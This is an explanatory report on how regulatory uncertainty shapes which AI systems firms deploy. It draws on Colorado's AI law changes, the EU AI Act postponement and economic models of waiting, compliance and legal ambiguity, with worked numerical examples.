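# How regulatory uncertainty shapes which AI systems firms choose to deploy

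## What does regulatory uncertainty mean, and how does it differ from strict regulation?

A firm faces regulatory uncertainty when it must act without knowing whether a rule will apply to it, when the rule will start, what it will require or how regulators will enforce it. Economists have studied the problem for decades, mostly in industries with expensive, long-lived equipment, such as power generation. It now affects artificial intelligence (AI) because banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies are buying AI systems while legislatures are still drafting, postponing and rewriting the laws on them. An employer that installs software to rank job applicants this winter may have to explain its rankings to rejected applicants next year, or the legislature may have dropped that requirement by then.

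Most AI laws divide duties between the provider, which develops or sells an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. A hospital that buys a program to flag suspicious X-rays is a deployer, and the company that trained the program is its provider. The choice of system is mostly the deployer's, but it can only choose from what providers are willing to offer, and providers face the same regulatory uncertainty.

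Stringency is how much a rule demands of a firm once the firm knows the rule's content. Managers who complain about "regulation" often mean both stringency and uncertainty, but either can change without the other. Suppose a lender knows that a coming rule on credit scoring will cost it $1 million a year. If it instead faces even odds of paying $2 million or nothing, the average cost is the same, but the lender no longer knows which cost to plan for. Economists call this a mean-preserving spread, in which outcomes become more dispersed while their average stays the same. If the lender then learns that the cost will be $2 million, stringency has doubled and the uncertainty is gone.

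Strict and light rules can each be certain or uncertain. A flat ban with a published start date and regular inspections is strict and certain. A duty to put a one-line notice on a website from a known date is light and certain. The same duty becomes uncertain if nobody can tell which programs it covers, and a broad duty of care with large penalties and no guidance is both strict and uncertain. The distinction matters for policy because a regulator can remove uncertainty by settling on a strict rule, but this does not help a firm whose real objection is the cost. It also matters for evidence, because a firm that holds back from AI while a law is pending may expect the law to be expensive, and researchers have to rule that out before attributing the decision to uncertainty.

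### Whether a rule will apply, and when

Colorado's AI law shows how long this question can stay open. Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, in 2024. The law blog Byte Back (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It required providers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care. High-risk systems are those that a law singles out for heavier duties because of their use, such as credit scoring. Polis signed with reservations and asked legislators to revisit the act before it took effect in February 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). They failed to agree in the 2025 regular session, and in a special session that year they agreed only to postpone the start, to June 30, 2026, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*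 (2026).

A working group of legislators, officials and other interested parties then spent the winter on a replacement for the 2024 act and released a proposal on March 17, 2026. Meanwhile xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to strike down the act on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department joined the case on its side. On April 27 a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the act, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* (2026). Legislators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, four days later. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records a final Senate vote of 34 to 1 on May 12 and Polis's signature on May 14. The new law's duties begin on January 1, 2027, and the 2024 act never took effect.

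A deployer that followed these changes had to plan for three start dates in two years, the last of which is for a different law. If it had already paid lawyers and auditors to meet the duty of care, some of that money was an irreversible cost, meaning one that a firm cannot recover when plans change.

The new date could also be delayed. When Polis signed the replacement, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the new law would take effect on January 1 "unless delayed by x.AI's pending legal challenge". x.AI had 28 days after the repeal to amend its complaint to cover the new law (Taft, *Colorado Act Legislation*, 2026), but it is unclear whether it did. The date had not moved by November 20, when *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave January 1 as the deadline.

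The European Union also postponed its requirements, but it left firms with a more definite answer. Its AI Act, in force since 2024, likewise places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which it classifies under its own rules. Those duties were due to apply on August 2, 2026, until an amending regulation, which lawyers call the AI Omnibus, postponed them. The Council of the EU adopted the amendment on June 29, and it was published in the Official Journal on July 24, nine days before the deadline. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* calls this "the very last minute". The amendment has been in force since July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

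The EU AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, now start on December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For high-risk systems inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, they start on August 2, 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives both dates and adds that the amendment clarifies a grace period in the Act. The grace period concerns systems already in use when the duties begin, so it could affect whether a firm launches now or later.

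The EU amendment mostly changes timing. Garrigues also lists changes to the rules on transparency and data processing, but the high-risk duties survive, and the National Law Review (2026) warns organisations against reading the amendment as a general pause. European deployers faced a strict law with an uncertain start date in the spring of 2026, and by August the law was still strict but the date was fixed. Colorado's legislators, by contrast, changed the date, the duties and the test for who is covered in a single bill.

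### What a rule requires, and which systems it covers

Legal ambiguity is uncertainty about the meaning or scope of an existing rule. The old Colorado act was quite ambiguous because it required "reasonable care", a standard that courts fill in after something has gone wrong. Shook, Hardy & Bacon count the removal of that duty as a simplification, and they are probably right. The replacement is less strict, and it is also somewhat less ambiguous because it lists fairly concrete tasks. A provider must give deployers documentation of a system's intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations. A deployer must notify consumers when they interact with the system and, within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, describe in plain language what the system did. Consumers can correct wrong personal data and ask for "meaningful human review". Providers and deployers must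 keep records for at least three years.

The state's attorney general must settle part of what remained by writing rules before January 1, 2027, when the law takes effect. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists draft rules on August 11, a revised draft by September 23, and comments until a hearing on October 26. Businesses at the hearing were discussing an interim draft dated October 6. The hearing was about two months before the law's start date, and a firm choosing hiring software that autumn could not yet be certain what a human reviewer would have to do for the review to count as "meaningful".

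Firms may also be unsure whether a law covers their system, and in Colorado this is the bigger unknown. The state's new act covers technology that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or a ranking, that people use to make decisions about individuals. That would include a great deal of ordinary software, but the output must also "materially influence" a decision about someone's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. A recruiter might receive a ranked list of 200 applicants but say that she reads every application anyway. Her employer owes the act's notices, explanations and reviews only if the ranking materially influences her choices.

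In August the attorney general's office was still asking the public how to define the phrase and how to divide responsibility when a deployer relies on a tool that an outside vendor operates (Ogletree Deakins, 2026). According to Byte Back, the draft would also extend duties to "midstream" developers, so a company between the original provider and the final user may be unsure whether it is covered. The US Chamber of Commerce objected to the interim draft's presumption about material influence and asked for a narrower one (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The Chamber is a business lobby, and a narrower test would also mean fewer duties for its members, so the request is partly about stringency.

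Settling the question in Colorado does not settle it elsewhere. California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's, and Zweifel-Keegan describes the two states' thresholds as "vastly different". The same hiring tool can therefore be covered in one state but not in the other.

A firm can try to put a system outside a rule's scope by redesigning it, describing it differently or moving it to another task. This scope avoidance has no equivalent for start dates, and it becomes both more tempting and riskier when the rule's boundary is unclear.

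### How regulators will enforce it

Enforcement uncertainty means that a firm may know its duties but not what will happen if it fails to meet them. In Colorado, the attorney general enforces the new act, which gives consumers no new right to sue. According to the covering letter to the October draft, enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms come into compliance. Crenshaw replied for the Chamber that such a statement does not bind later decisions or define "egregious" or "intentional". The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between final rules and binding duties or, failing that, for the enforcement policy to be written into the rules.

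The criticism of the letter is fair, but the statute also protects firms. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a firm 60 days' notice and a chance to fix a violation before taking action, as long as the violation can be fixed. This gives a deployer in 2027 real protection against penalties for honest mistakes. Its remaining uncertainty is about violations that can't be fixed, such as failing to give a rejected applicant an explanation they needed months ago.

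### Federal action against state AI laws

In the United States, there is a further reason to doubt whether a state rule will last. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) states that the order's purpose is to spare American AI developers an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" of varying state laws. That complaint is largely about cost rather than uncertainty, because fifty different state laws would be expensive to follow even if each one were clear.

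An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so its effect depends on lawsuits, agencies and Congress. Taft notes that the order named Colorado's 2024 act. The Justice Department intervened within months, a court then blocked enforcement, and by mid-May the state had repealed the act. It is hard to say how much federal pressure contributed, since the governor had wanted changes from the start and the working group made its proposal before the court's order. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported a federal proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had repealed two months earlier.

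Minnesota, by contrast, banned AI "nudification", the generation of realistic intimate images of people. The ban took effect on August 1, 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that xAI sued days earlier and that the Justice Department filed in its support. On September 4 the court refused to suspend the law, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, and xAI appealed. The judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing, three months after the law passed, and on the absence of irreparable harm. The ruling is therefore a poor guide to whether such laws would survive a timely challenge. A firm with customers in several states has to guess whether each statute it is preparing for will survive.

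The same administration also ordered new US federal documents to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", in Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026 (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still using the old term. The legal definition of AI is unchanged for now, but the order starts work on a new one. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), warns that federal wording could diverge from the terms in state laws and company compliance programs.

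### What a firm actually chooses

These unknowns affect several decisions within what is usually called "adopting AI". A mid-sized lender, for example, decides whether to deploy an AI system at all and whether to use it to approve loans or only to draft letters to customers. It also chooses between kinds of system, such as a scoring formula with a dozen inputs or a large model whose reasoning its staff cannot trace. It then picks a supplier or builds the system itself, and decides whether to run it in one branch or in all of them. Doubt about scope probably affects the choice of use most, while doubt about timing probably has most effect on whether to start now. A survey that asks only whether the lender "uses AI" would record the same answer for the letter-drafting tool and the loan-approval model.

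Some of these choices will look cautious but may not make the systems safer. A safer system is less likely to cause harm in actual use, and the evidence for that is outcomes such as wrong refusals, missed diagnoses and people losing benefits they were owed. A less scrutinised system is one that regulators, auditors or the public examine less. For example, the lender might replace its loan-approval model with a general-purpose chatbot that loan officers consult informally. This would reduce scrutiny, because nobody would document the chatbot's advice and the lender could argue that the officers make the decisions. The advice may well be worse than the model's, but nobody would be collecting the records needed to find out.

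The two properties can also improve together. A lender that replaces a doubtful model with a simple, well-tested formula might reduce both its errors and the attention it receives. A hospital, by contrast, might accept more scrutiny to get a safer product, if the better program is the one that went through a regulator's review. A system's legal category alone determines neither its safety nor the scrutiny it receives. When legislators narrowed Colorado's law, some systems fell outside its scope without becoming any safer or more dangerous. Supervision can also come from outside AI law, since a bank answers to its supervisors for the models it relies on.

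### How researchers measure uncertainty

Researchers cannot observe uncertainty directly, so they use proxies. The most familiar are newspaper indexes, which track the share of articles that contain words for all three of the economy, policy and uncertainty. These indexes provide long monthly series that are good for comparing one year with another, but they measure what editors find newsworthy. A fight between a president and a state would raise such an index, while uncertainty about the definition of "materially influence" would barely affect it, even though that definition may matter far more to a Colorado employer.

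Researchers can use company documents to measure regulatory uncertainty closer to the level of the individual firm. Listed companies describe their risks in annual filings, and their managers answer investors' questions on quarterly earnings calls, so a program can count how often references to regulation appear near words such as "risk" or "unclear". However, lawyers tend to carry risk paragraphs over from year to year, and managers have reasons to blame a weak quarter on regulation. Private companies, most hospitals and public agencies file no such documents, which is a serious gap because they are among the main deployers of AI.

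Surveys let researchers ask about regulatory uncertainty directly, reach small firms and public bodies, and focus on a particular law or purchase. But respondents who find a rule expensive may report it as uncertain, and researchers need to keep the two apart. Careful questionnaires have separate questions about what firms expect a rule to cost and how sure they are of that figure. Many questionnaires don't separate these questions, and trade associations with a stake in looser rules commission some of them.

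Court rulings and legislative votes have dates, so researchers can compare firms' behaviour before and after them, but firms often anticipate them. By the time Polis signed the Colorado repeal, the working group's proposal had been public for eight weeks, and any firm paying attention had already adjusted. The repeal also made the law less strict, replaced one ambiguous standard with another and pushed back the start date, all at the same time. If Colorado employers bought more hiring software that summer, a researcher could not tell from the signing date which of those changes they were responding to. The EU postponement is a somewhat cleaner test, because the date moved while most of the high-risk duties stayed the same. But a longer delay also lowers the present value of the law's costs, so a rise in European deployments after July 2026 could come from the delay itself as much as from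 knowing the date.

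## Why does uncertainty about future rules make firms wait?

A firm that buys an AI system before a rule is final may find that the rule makes the system unprofitable, and it usually can't get its money back. If it waits a year, it knows the rule and can drop the purchase. Economists call the gain from keeping a decision open to learn more the "option value of waiting." They worked out most of the theory between 1980 and the mid-1990s with factories, mines and machinery in mind, but it applies to any purchase that a firm can postpone and can't undo.

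### A worked example

Suppose a lender is considering a loan-approval system that costs $100,000, none of it recoverable. Legislators will settle the rules in a year, and the lender thinks light and strict rules are equally likely. After compliance costs, the system would be worth $180,000 over its life under light rules and $60,000 under strict ones.

Deploying now costs 100 and brings 120 on average, a gain of 20. A lender that only compared expected benefits with costs would go ahead. If it waits, it will deploy only under light rules, for a gain of 80. There is a 50% chance of light rules and the gain arrives a year later, so at a 10% discount rate waiting is worth 0.5 × 80 / 1.1 = 36.4. That is 16.4 more than deploying now, so the lender waits.

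Now suppose the system will be worth 130 under light rules and 110 under strict ones. The average is still 120, and deploying now still gains 20. The lender would buy the system under either rule, so waiting a year only delays the gain and reduces its present value to 18.2. The lender therefore deploys at once. Changing the two values to 180 and 60 keeps the average the same (a mean-preserving spread), and that change alone makes the lender wait.

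| Value under light / strict rules | Gain from deploying now | Gain from waiting a year | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 / 60 | 20 | 36.4 | Wait |
| 130 / 110 | 20 | 18.2 | Deploy |
| 110 for certain | 10 | 9.1 | Deploy |
| 220 / 60 | 40 | 54.5 | Wait |

In this example, uncertainty about the rules makes the lender delay buying a system worth 120 on average. If the lender knew that a stricter rule would make the system worth exactly 110, it would deploy it immediately. But if it knew that the rules would leave the system worth only 90, it would never buy it.

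### Why bad news matters more than good news

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980; final version 1983) gives the general rule that a firm should make an irreversible investment only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that later news will reveal the investment as a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake.

Waiting a year costs the lender 1.8, the discount on an expected gain of 20. But it also lets the lender avoid paying 100 for something worth 60. That loss of 40 has a probability of one half, so avoiding it is worth 18.2 after discounting. Subtracting 1.8 gives the same 16.4 advantage for waiting. If the possible values were 130 and 110, buying would be worthwhile either way, so the lender would do better to act now if delay cost anything at all.

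The size of the good outcome hardly affects the decision. Raising the value under light rules from 180 to 220 doubles the gain from deploying now, but the lender still waits because the possible mistake is as large as before. It would keep waiting until that value passed 540. Raising the value under strict rules from 60 to about 93, however, would make it deploy. Such a firm should care much less about how lenient a law might be than about the harshest version that could plausibly pass. Bernanke showed that this result holds for investors who like risk as well as for those who avoid it.

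Waiting is also worthwhile only if the rules arrive reasonably soon. Suppose the system would earn 10 a year, in today's money, until then. If the rules arrive in one year, deploying now is worth 30 and waiting is worth 36.4. If they arrive in two years, deploying now is worth 40 and waiting is worth only 33.1. Bernanke concluded that uncertainty does not delay investment at all when there is no prospect of it ending soon.

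A law like Colorado's, which has had three successive start dates, is hard for a firm to plan around. Each time legislators postpone it, a lender that expects an answer within a year will again find it worthwhile to wait, because the months it has already lost don't affect that choice. A lender that had noticed the pattern would expect a longer wait and might reasonably stop waiting.

The less a firm knows, the more it can learn in a year. Bernanke modeled an investor's estimate of the odds of good returns as the proportions of white and black marbles in an urn. Each new observation adds one marble. When the urn is nearly empty, a single marble shifts the estimate a lot, and the investor commits less. A new AI statute with no enforcement history is like a nearly empty urn, so firms have more reason to wait for the first few cases than for the fiftieth.

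### How large the hurdle can get

In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982; final version 1986), McDonald and Siegel asked how far benefits must exceed costs before a firm should commit. Their opening example was a canal through the Everglades. The government can't undo the damage from building it, but can reverse a decision not to build at any time, so benefits that merely exceed costs are not enough to justify building.

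They let the value of the project drift randomly over time and found that the firm should invest once benefits reach the cost multiplied by ε/(ε − 1). The number ε is the solution above 1 of

½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε = ρ

where σ measures how much the project's value fluctuates, α is its expected growth rate and ρ is the discount rate. More fluctuation pushes ε towards 1 and the hurdle up. With σ² at 0.02 (swings of about 14% a year), no expected growth and a 2% discount rate, ε is exactly 2, and the firm should hold out until benefits are double the cost. A project whose benefits only equal its cost is worthless to a firm that must decide today. If the firm can wait, the same project is worth 25 cents for every dollar of cost.

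Laws tend to change in steps, so that multiple is only a rough guide to how firms should treat a pending AI statute. Stokey (2013), in *Wait-and-See*, modelled a closer case, in which a firm knows the date of a single tax reform but not the new rate. The firm always stops investing for some time before the reform. The pause is short if the possible rates are close together, and if the reform is far off, the firm keeps investing at first. In her numerical example, the tax rate is 20% and will become either 22% or 42%, at nearly even odds, in six months. The firm invests nothing for those six months, then launches the projects it has stored up, and this burst of investment is larger if the new rate is the lower one.

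Stokey also found that firms can delay investment when they know a tax cut is coming, because their profits will be higher after it. A lull in investment before a new law therefore doesn't prove that uncertainty caused it.

### What makes waiting stop paying

The standard account of the theory is Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book, *Investment under Uncertainty*. Their 1997 paper, *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, reduced it to three conditions: future profits are uncertain, the firm can't recover some of its costs, and it can choose when to invest. Weakening any one weakens the case for waiting.

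A lender that waits gives up the profit the system would have earned before the rules arrived. If that first-year profit, which is in addition to the 180 or 60, exceeds 16.4, the lender should deploy now.

Refunds also help, but they have to be large. Suppose the lender could return the system if the rules turned out strict. A refund below 60 would change nothing, because keeping the system would be worth more. Deploying now matches the 36.4 from waiting only if the lender can recover about 93 of the 100, in today's money. If the supplier pays a year later, even a full refund falls just short, because the lender loses a year's interest. Dixit and Pindyck describe the right to pull out as an option in itself, which encourages the firm to invest, while the chance to invest later encourages it to wait.

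A firm can't count on resale to recover what it spent on an AI system. Dixit and Pindyck point out that a steel company wants to sell its plant when the steel market is depressed, which is when other firms will pay little for it. A strict AI rule would similarly lower the resale value of a lender's system, because other lenders in the state would be trying to drop the same kind of system at the same time.

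### Which kinds of system uncertainty favours

These sums are about whether to buy one system, but a lender normally chooses among several, and they differ in how much it would lose if the rules are strict. Suppose it could subscribe to the same loan-approval system for the same total of 100, spread over the system's life. Before the rules arrive, it would pay 15 in fees and get 12 of benefit. If the rules are strict, it cancels, having lost 3. If they are light, it continues and gains 80. Subscribing now is worth 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 3 = 38.5, compared with 36.4 for waiting and 20 for buying outright today. A lender that needed a system this year would pay up to 37 more in later fees for the version it could cancel, since it would owe those fees only if the rules were light.

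The theory therefore has implications for which systems firms choose as well as when they deploy them. While rules are unsettled, firms should favour pilots, subscriptions and systems with replaceable components over custom systems deeply integrated with their other software. If a new rule makes one model unusable, a hospital that can replace that model and keep its data connections and staff training loses far less than one that has to start again.

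Cancelling a subscription ends the fees but not the firm's liability for decisions the system has already influenced, such as a refused loan, so a subscription is harder to reverse legally than financially. The theory ranks systems only by how much money a firm can get back, so it does not show that a subscription is safer than a custom system.

### Pilot, wait or deploy

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that has three options while AI improves at an uncertain pace. The firm can deploy now, paying the full cost and earning current profits, but its installed system then captures only a fraction ρ of later improvements. It can wait to see how good the technology becomes and deploy only if that would be profitable. Or it can run a pilot, which costs a little and earns nothing but teaches the firm how to use AI, and then make the same decision later with more skill.

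The paper gives exact conditions for each choice. Greater uncertainty with an unchanged average raises the value of waiting and of piloting but leaves the value of deploying now where it was, just as the lender's gain from deploying stayed at 20. A pilot beats plain waiting when it costs less than the discounted amount by which its lessons are expected to raise the value of the later decision. Deploying now beats both when ρ reaches the threshold

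ρ* = (V − D₀) / B

Here V is the value of piloting or waiting, whichever is greater. D₀ is the value of deploying a system that captures no later improvement, and B is what the firm would gain by capturing all of it. Tewari calls ρ modularity because a system with replaceable parts can capture more of the improvement.

In one illustrative case, a system with ρ of 0.2 makes deployment worth −0.098, waiting 0.014 and a pilot 0.117, so the firm pilots. With ρ at 0.8, deployment is worth 0.358 and is the best option. The firm deploys once ρ passes about 0.48, but in a case with faster expected progress that threshold rises to about 0.73. Faster expected progress in AI can therefore be a reason to put off committing to today's system. *Policy Uncertainty and Technology Adoption* (Dehghani, 2014) reports a similar result from a model where subsidies are also uncertain. In that model, faster innovation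 raises the threshold for adopting, and firms may adopt later if the advances are large or frequent.

Tewari discloses working at Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software, and possibly holding investments whose value the paper's themes could affect. Readers can check the algebra, so the affiliation matters more for the choice of question than for the results. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates. The larger problem for this report is that the model deals with uncertain technical progress and does not represent laws.

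The logic of Tewari's model applies here in part. Suppose the lender can run a pilot for 10 that will add 30 to the system's value whenever it deploys. Under light rules the later gain is then 110, so running the pilot and waiting is worth 0.5 × 110 / 1.1 − 10 = 40. This is better than waiting without a pilot, and would be at any pilot cost below 13.6. But a pilot can have legal consequences that the firm in Tewari's model never faces. Testing the system on last year's closed applications probably creates few new duties, but a lender that tests it on live applicants may already owe them the notices and explanations it hoped to put off.

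### Where the theory stops working

Rivals are the most common reason not to wait. Stokey notes that the firm in her model delays only because the opportunity will probably still be there later; if several investors could take the same project, they would race for it and nobody would wait. McDonald and Siegel consider an innovator whose product others can copy or overtake, and find that a greater risk of losing the opportunity works like a higher interest rate and lowers the hurdle for investing. If the lender expects to lose business worth more than 16.4 to a faster competitor, it should deploy despite the uncertainty. Public agencies and hospitals without a nearby competitor face less of this pressure, so they should wait more, other things being equal.

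A firm that waits also learns nothing about questions it can answer only by using a system. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, separates technical uncertainty, which a firm resolves only by undertaking the project, from uncertainty about outside conditions such as input prices. Whether a triage program suits a particular emergency department is a technical uncertainty. The content of a statute is mostly an outside condition, which the hospital can learn without deploying the program. Legal ambiguity is somewhere in between, because a firm may learn how a regulator interprets a phrase only by deploying a system and being asked about it. Unclear standards affect how carefully firms act as well as when they act.

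Uncertainty can increase a firm's spending on research even as it reduces spending on equipment, because research produces the information the firm lacks. Tewari cites Ross and colleagues (2018), who found that uncertainty can increase research and development in firms that are well placed to learn. A bank that freezes its AI purchases while a rule is pending may also be expanding its AI research team, which a count of deployed systems would not show.

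Uncertainty about policy can also speed up investment. In *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, Hassett and Metcalf (1994) found that uncertainty about tax rates, which stay constant for years and then jump, hastens investment, while uncertainty about prices slows it. In the published version (1999), they concluded more cautiously that the time to investment can fall as uncertainty rises. In AI law, an exemption for existing systems could have this effect. If the lender's system would keep its light treatment permanently as long as it was running before the new rules began, deploying now would be worth 80 and waiting 36.4, so the lender would deploy now.

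Few theorists have modelled regulation, as opposed to taxes or prices. Jeon (2024), in *Time-to-Build, Regulation, and Investment*, compares a rule that blocks revenue for a known period with one that blocks it for an uncertain period of the same average length. The uncertain rule can distort investment less, because it may end early enough for the firm to start when it would have wanted to. Jeon also finds that a block of known length does no harm if the project takes longer to build than the block lasts. A hospital that needs eighteen months to connect a diagnostic system to its records loses nothing from a twelve-month ban on using it, provided that it knows how long the ban will last and starts work now.

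## When a rule is unclear, do firms take more care, less care or leave the field?

Not every firm can wait for clarity, and a law can stay vague for years after it takes effect. A lender that deploys a loan-approval system under such a law has to decide how much to spend on testing it and documenting its decisions without knowing what a court or regulator will later consider enough. Economists of law have studied this choice since the 1980s, mostly in cases of accidents, pollution and antitrust. They found that an unclear standard can make a firm more or less careful than the law intends, depending largely on the size of the penalty and the degree of uncertainty.

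### A worked example

Suppose each unit of care costs a firm 1, and a firm whose care falls below the legal standard pays a fixed penalty of 100. If everyone knows the standard is 50, the firm can spend 50 on care or pay 100. It chooses exactly 50 units of care, since more would gain it nothing.

Now suppose the firm knows only that the standard lies between 30 and 70, with every value equally likely. The average is still 50, but care of 50 now carries an even chance of the penalty, so its expected cost is 50 + 0.5 × 100 = 100. Care of 60 has an expected cost of 60 + 0.25 × 100 = 85, and care of 70 costs 70 with no risk of the penalty. Within the range, each extra unit of care costs 1 and lowers the expected penalty by 100/40 = 2.5, so the firm chooses 70.

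Whether the firm still deploys the system depends on what the system earns. The firm would gain 40 from a system that earns 90 under the known standard and gains 20 under the unclear one, so it still deploys the system, with more care than before. It would have gained 10 from a system that earns 60 but now loses 10, so it drops that system for a use outside the rule that earns 5, such as drafting letters to customers. The firm does the same with any system that earns between 55 and 75.

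If the penalty is 60 and the standard could be anywhere from 10 to 90, the average standard is again 50. But an extra unit of care lowers the expected penalty by only 60/80 = 0.75, which is less than the unit costs. Care of 90 would cost 90, care of 50 would cost 50 + 0.5 × 60 = 80, and no care costs 60. The firm therefore takes no care and accepts the penalty. If it had known the standard was 50, it would have complied, because 50 is less than 60.

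| Penalty | Standard | Care the firm takes | Its total cost | System earning 90 | System earning 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50, known | 50 | 50 | Deploys, gains 40 | Deploys, gains 10 |
| 100 | 30 to 70 | 70 | 70 | Deploys, gains 20 | Drops it, gains 5 elsewhere |
| 60 | 50, known | 50 | 50 | Deploys, gains 40 | Deploys, gains 10 |
| 60 | 10 to 90 | 0 | 60 | Deploys without care, gains 30 | Drops it, gains 5 elsewhere |

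Legal ambiguity can therefore lead a firm to deploy a safer system, choose a system outside the rule, take no care or, if it has no other use worth pursuing, deploy nothing. In this example, the firm meets the strictest plausible standard if that costs less than the penalty, and otherwise takes no care, so a little ambiguity makes it more careful but a lot leads it to take no care. With a penalty of 60, it spends 55 on care if the plausible standards range from 45 to 55, and nothing if they range from 35 to 65.

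Uncertain enforcement lowers the expected penalty. If a firm expects regulators to catch only half of violators, a penalty of 100 becomes an expected penalty of 50, and the firm that took care of 70 when faced with the range of 30 to 70 now takes none.

The choice is extreme because every standard in the range is equally likely. If the probability instead peaks at 50 and falls linearly to zero at 30 and 70, the firm facing the penalty of 100 chooses 66 and accepts a 2% chance of paying it.

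Extra care makes the system safer only if it goes into preventing harm, such as by testing the system on applicants like the firm's own. Spending on legal opinions and paperwork makes the firm easier to defend in court but leaves its borrowers no better off.

### Why the effect can go either way

The original analysis is by Richard Craswell and John Calfee. Craswell and Calfee (1984), in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards*, wrote for lawyers, and Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, for economists. In between, Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out the mathematics. Their example is a railroad whose sparks may set fire to neighboring fields, and x is the level of risk that the railroad chooses. A court that finds it liable makes it pay for all the expected harm. Whether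 it takes too much risk depends on the sign of

[1 − F(x\*)] L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) L(x\*)

where x\* is the level of risk that is best for society as a whole, L(x) is the harm, and F(x) is the chance that a court holds the railroad liable. L′ and F′ are the rates at which harm and that chance rise with risk. A positive result means too little care and a negative one too much.

The first half of the formula is the extra harm from a little more risk, multiplied by the chance that the railroad escapes paying for it. This is the familiar reason weak enforcement deters poorly. The second half is how quickly extra risk raises the chance of liability, multiplied by the full amount the railroad would owe. Economists who studied deterrence had mostly overlooked this second half. They assumed that only the amount of policing set the odds of punishment, but a more careful firm is also less likely to lose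 its case.

For a fixed penalty K, the formula simplifies to L′(x\*) − K F′(x\*). In the worked example, if 50 is also the best level of care for society, the first term is 1. The formula then gives 1 − 100/40 = −1.5 for the higher penalty, which means too much care, and 1 − 60/80 = 0.25 for the lower one, which means too little. But it tests only small changes around x\*, so it can miss cases where a firm gives up on care altogether. With a penalty of 60 and a range of 30 to 70, it gives −0.5, which implies too much care, but full care would cost 70, so the firm would rather pay the penalty of 60.

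Calfee and Craswell showed that courts' errors don't cancel out, even if courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient. When the possible standards are spread evenly around the best one, firms that would pay for all the harm usually take too much care. They are most likely to take too little when the best level of risk is close to zero, because the damages they are trying to avoid are then small. Calfee and Craswell also showed that firms that dislike risk tend to take even more care.

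### When a firm pays only for its shortfall

In the worked example, a firm that just misses the standard pays as much as one that ignored it, and this sudden jump in liability leads firms to take extra care. Calfee and Craswell found that if a court charges a firm only for the additional harm caused by falling short of the standard, uncertainty can reduce care but not increase it.

Colorado's right to fix a violation after notice may have a similar effect. Suppose each unit of care costs a firm 1 at the start, or 1.60 if the firm adds it after a notice. If the standard were known to be 50, the firm would meet it from the start. If the standard could be anywhere from 30 to 70, the firm takes 45 units of care, because beyond that point the chance of needing another unit falls below 1/1.60, or 62.5%. With a range of 10 to 90, it takes 40. These reductions are modest compared with the fall to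 zero in the worked example, and the firm adds the missing care once the attorney general notifies it of a violation.

But the attorney general won't send every firm a notice. If the firm expects an inspection only half the time, late care costs it 0.80 a unit on average, which is less than doing the work now. It would then do nothing until a notice arrived, whether or not the standard was clear. The right to fix mistakes protects honest deployers from the cliff, but inspections are still needed to keep the others careful.

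### Precise rules and open standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules, whose content is fixed in advance, and standards, whose content a court or regulator decides afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and "drive reasonably" is a standard. Colorado's repealed duty of "reasonable care" was a standard, while the 30-day deadline for explaining a refusal in its new law is a rule.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the leading economic account, compares the costs of rules and standards. Rules usually cost more to write, because legislators and regulators must work out what the law requires before anyone acts. Standards cost less to write, but everyone who has to follow one must guess what it requires, and a court must work that out again in each case. People are more likely to comply with a rule when they can find out cheaply what it requires. For example, if 5,000 employers have to decide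 whether their hiring software "materially influences" decisions, a definition from the attorney general could save each of them the cost of a legal opinion.

Kaplow also separated the choice between rules and standards from the choice of how detailed a law should be, since both rules and standards can be crude or detailed. A crude rule covers some harmless systems and misses some harmful ones. For example, a law covering every hiring tool that ranks applicants would be clear, but it would treat a typing test the same as a model that nobody can explain.

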